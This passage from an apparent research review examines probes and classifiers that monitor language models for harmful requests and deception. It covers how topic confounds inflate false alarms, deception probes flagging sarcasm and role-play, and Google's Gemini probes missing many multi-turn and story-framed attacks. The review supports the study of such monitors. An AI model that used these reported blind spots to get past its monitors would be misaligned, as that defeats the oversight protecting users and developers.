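In another approach, Schwarz trained probes without matched pairs, using about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Schwarz whitened the representations, which reduces the weight of directions in which requests with the same label vary a lot. Topic is likely to be one of those directions in a collection that covers many subjects. With thresholds set on a separate part of this collection, the whitened probes caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main 70 pairs and blocked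 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, they caught 81% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%.

These are the best results for probes that had no matched pairs to learn from, but they may be optimistic. Before testing this method with fixed thresholds, Schwarz already knew that it ranked the pairs well. The data, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens also changed together, so we can't tell how much whitening contributed.

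Deleting directions did much worse than reducing their weight. Schwarz removed the smallest set of directions that captured 90% of the squared size of the harmless requests' representations, then trained a new probe on what remained. AUROC on the main pairs fell to between 0.38 and 0.63. The deleted directions probably encode much of the topic, but they evidently also contained most of the usable evidence of harm. However, the deletion was far cruder than LEACE because it removed whatever was prominent in harmless requests, whether or not it related to topic.

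The pairs are open to dispute. Nobody else labelled them by hand, although Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them without showing it the original labels. The model agreed with 94% of the labels and judged the topic to be the same in 93% of pairs, but it found the form of the request similar in only 72%. Excluding the pairs whose labels it disputed changed the results little.

### What a harmful-intent direction contains

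Other research appears to show that models have a separate signal for harmful intent. Llorente-Saguer looked for one in 12 small models from four families, each in three versions: before instruction tuning, after it, and after the ability to refuse was removed. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 everyday requests had an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the ability to refuse changed AUROC by at most 0.003, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The direction also worked on two harmful collections not used to fit it.

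But Llorente-Saguer also fitted directions by contrasting AdvBench with Alpaca, and Schwarz adapted the probes in the matched-pair test from this design. A direction can be stable across models and still largely represent topic. Llorente-Saguer did not test matched pairs, so the results can't separate harm from topic.

Llorente-Saguer also found no single direction for harm. One probe took the largest value of each dimension over the request's tokens, and another used only the last token of the formatted prompt. Both detected harm well, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart. Projecting out the last-token direction lowered the last-token probe's AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 but changed the other kind of probe's AUROC by at most 0.02. Developers who erase topic from one probe's input vector therefore can't assume they have erased it from another's.

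A direction may also become much less effective when developers train the model further. In Gemma 3, a direction fitted on the original model caught 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-trained version at a 1% false positive rate, while a newly fitted one caught 75.1%. AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922, a drop too small to show how poorly the old direction would work in practice.

The same problem affects classifiers that don't use activations. The guard model ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Two other guard models caught 93% and more than 99%. Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a popular service. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, that rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, or at least 100 for every harmful request caught.

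In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm into 55 kinds, such as employment scams and data theft. They trained a probe for each kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using 10 harmful prompts and 10 prompts from Alpaca. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples, but in every layer except one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in their weights. One explanation is that the probes mainly learned to recognise Alpaca prompts, which served as the harmless examples for all of them.

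The probes' behaviour on other text fits that explanation. Accuracy fell to 65% when Shah and colleagues combined them and tested the combination on other harmful requests and on school mathematics problems. The highest-scoring words included "website" for employment scams and "Halifax" for weapons.

Shah and colleagues also deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probes were still highly accurate. In a similar test by Llorente-Saguer, AUROC fell to an average of 0.60 for probes that use the largest values and 0.78 for last-token probes. The two studies used activations from different parts of the models. Also, many directions can separate 20 prompts in a space with thousands of dimensions. Neither result shows whether harm itself has one direction or many.

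### Probes that mistake a performance for a lie

Monitors for deception have a similar confound. They should detect a model that is trying to mislead someone, but their training examples of deception also contain falsehoods and role-play. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two existing deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B on responses that contained these features without any attempt to deceive. In separate tests, the model gave sarcastic answers, played a game in which every answer had to be wrong, and recited an actor's line that contained a lie.

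Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses in these three tests. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie from fiction, so a lie in the text can't fully explain the flags. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96% of the responses, while the probe trained on instructions to complete facts honestly or dishonestly flagged 4%.

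Every response in these tests was honest, so the tests measure false positives but not how the miss rate would change if developers removed the influence of role-play. A model that really deceives someone may also do so by playing a part. The researchers limit their conclusion to these two probes, and probes trained on other data might work better.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues dealt with topic mainly through the training data. They trained their probes on attacks, ordinary prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless security requests that resemble attacks. One hard negative is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short examples. The table compares the researchers' selected probe with two language models prompted to detect attacks.

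| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

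The probe missed as many short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did but flagged only half as many harmless security requests. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* did far worse, blocking most of the matched harmless requests. The models, test requests and probe designs differed, so hard negatives may not explain the whole improvement. The topic still affected the probe, which was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security request as an ordinary prompt. It also missed far more of the attacks that unfolded over several turns or took the form of a story.

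The researchers accept some of these false alarms on purpose. To compare detectors, they calculate a weighted average of the error rates on their test sets. They give the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5, and the false positive rate on hard negatives a weight of 2. Attacks are rare and ordinary prompts are very common, so even a small error rate on ordinary prompts would affect many people. But the weights mean that wrongly flagging a security professional counts a twenty-fifth as much as wrongly flagging any other user. The data used to set the threshold contained no hard negatives, so these professionals had no influence on it.

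A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes a short attack in a long document, and the simplest one missed 99% of such attacks. A probe that takes the highest score anywhere in the document has many more chances of a false alarm when the document is long, and one of this kind flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

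Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. Requests with low scores pass, requests with high scores count as attacks, and the language model decides only the cases in between. The best combination sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. This arrangement helps with a confound only if the confounded requests score in the middle range, since a harmless request with a very high score gets no second check. Flash's check is also unreliable on this topic, since Flash alone flagged 14% of the harmless security requests.

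### When someone checks the flags

When a system refuses requests automatically, each false positive denies someone help. If a monitor only flags suspicious requests for a reviewer, the reviewer can correct false positives but never sees the requests the monitor misses. A confound that helps such a monitor find harm can therefore be worth keeping.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests about malware, 50 of them harmful. A probe that reacts to the topic flags all 1,000. After developers remove the topic information, it flags 100 of the harmless requests and misses 10 of the harmful ones. A reviewer who checks the flagged requests wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless ones and lets through 4% of the harmful ones.

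| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic kept, no review | 950 | 0 |
| Topic removed, no review | 100 | 10 |
| Topic kept, flags reviewed | 38 | 2 |
| Topic removed, flags reviewed | 4 | 12 |

Removing the topic adds about 10 misses with or without review. It spares 850 people a refusal without review, which may well be worth the extra misses, but only 34 with review. The Llama probe in Schwarz's test would be useless for refusing requests but could work as a first stage, because it caught all 70 harmful requests and flagged none of the 250 harmless ones from XSTest.

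The argument works only if the service can review 1,000 requests instead of 140 and nothing happens to users before the review. The reviewer must also have more information than the probe or better judgement. A security tester with permission and a criminal without it might send exactly the same words, and no probe can distinguish them from the text alone, but a reviewer who can see the rest of the conversation or check the user's authorisation might. If the reviewer is a language model with the same confound, or a person who tends to trust the flag, many of the 950 harmless requests will stay blocked.

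Review also burdens people whose requests turn out to be harmless. If the confound is a dialect or a group's name instead of a topic, a monitor that still relies on it subjects some groups' conversations to far more scrutiny than others'. Counting only blocked requests would miss this disparity.

### Erasing topic from a monitor

No published study appears to have tested task-conditional erasure (TC-LEACE) in a deployed monitor. None of the probe studies above compares the same probe's miss rates on matched pairs before and after linear erasure of topic, at the same false positive rate. Schwarz also did not test deeper networks, larger training sets or interventions on the model's computation.

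The usual training data would not allow such a test. If every harmful example has a sensitive topic and no harmless one does, the labels for topic and harm are identical. LEACE would then remove all the linear evidence of harm along with the topic. Task-conditional erasure would remove nothing, because the topic doesn't vary among examples with the same harm label. Developers would first have to collect harmless requests on sensitive topics, as Google did.

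Once developers have such requests, they can train the probe on them directly, so an eraser is worth using only if it improves on that. It might do so when matched examples are scarce, or when several monitors share the same representation. Developers would also have to fit the eraser to the combined vector that the probe takes as input. An eraser fitted to single tokens gives no guarantee for a probe that takes the largest value over many tokens, because taking a maximum is not linear.
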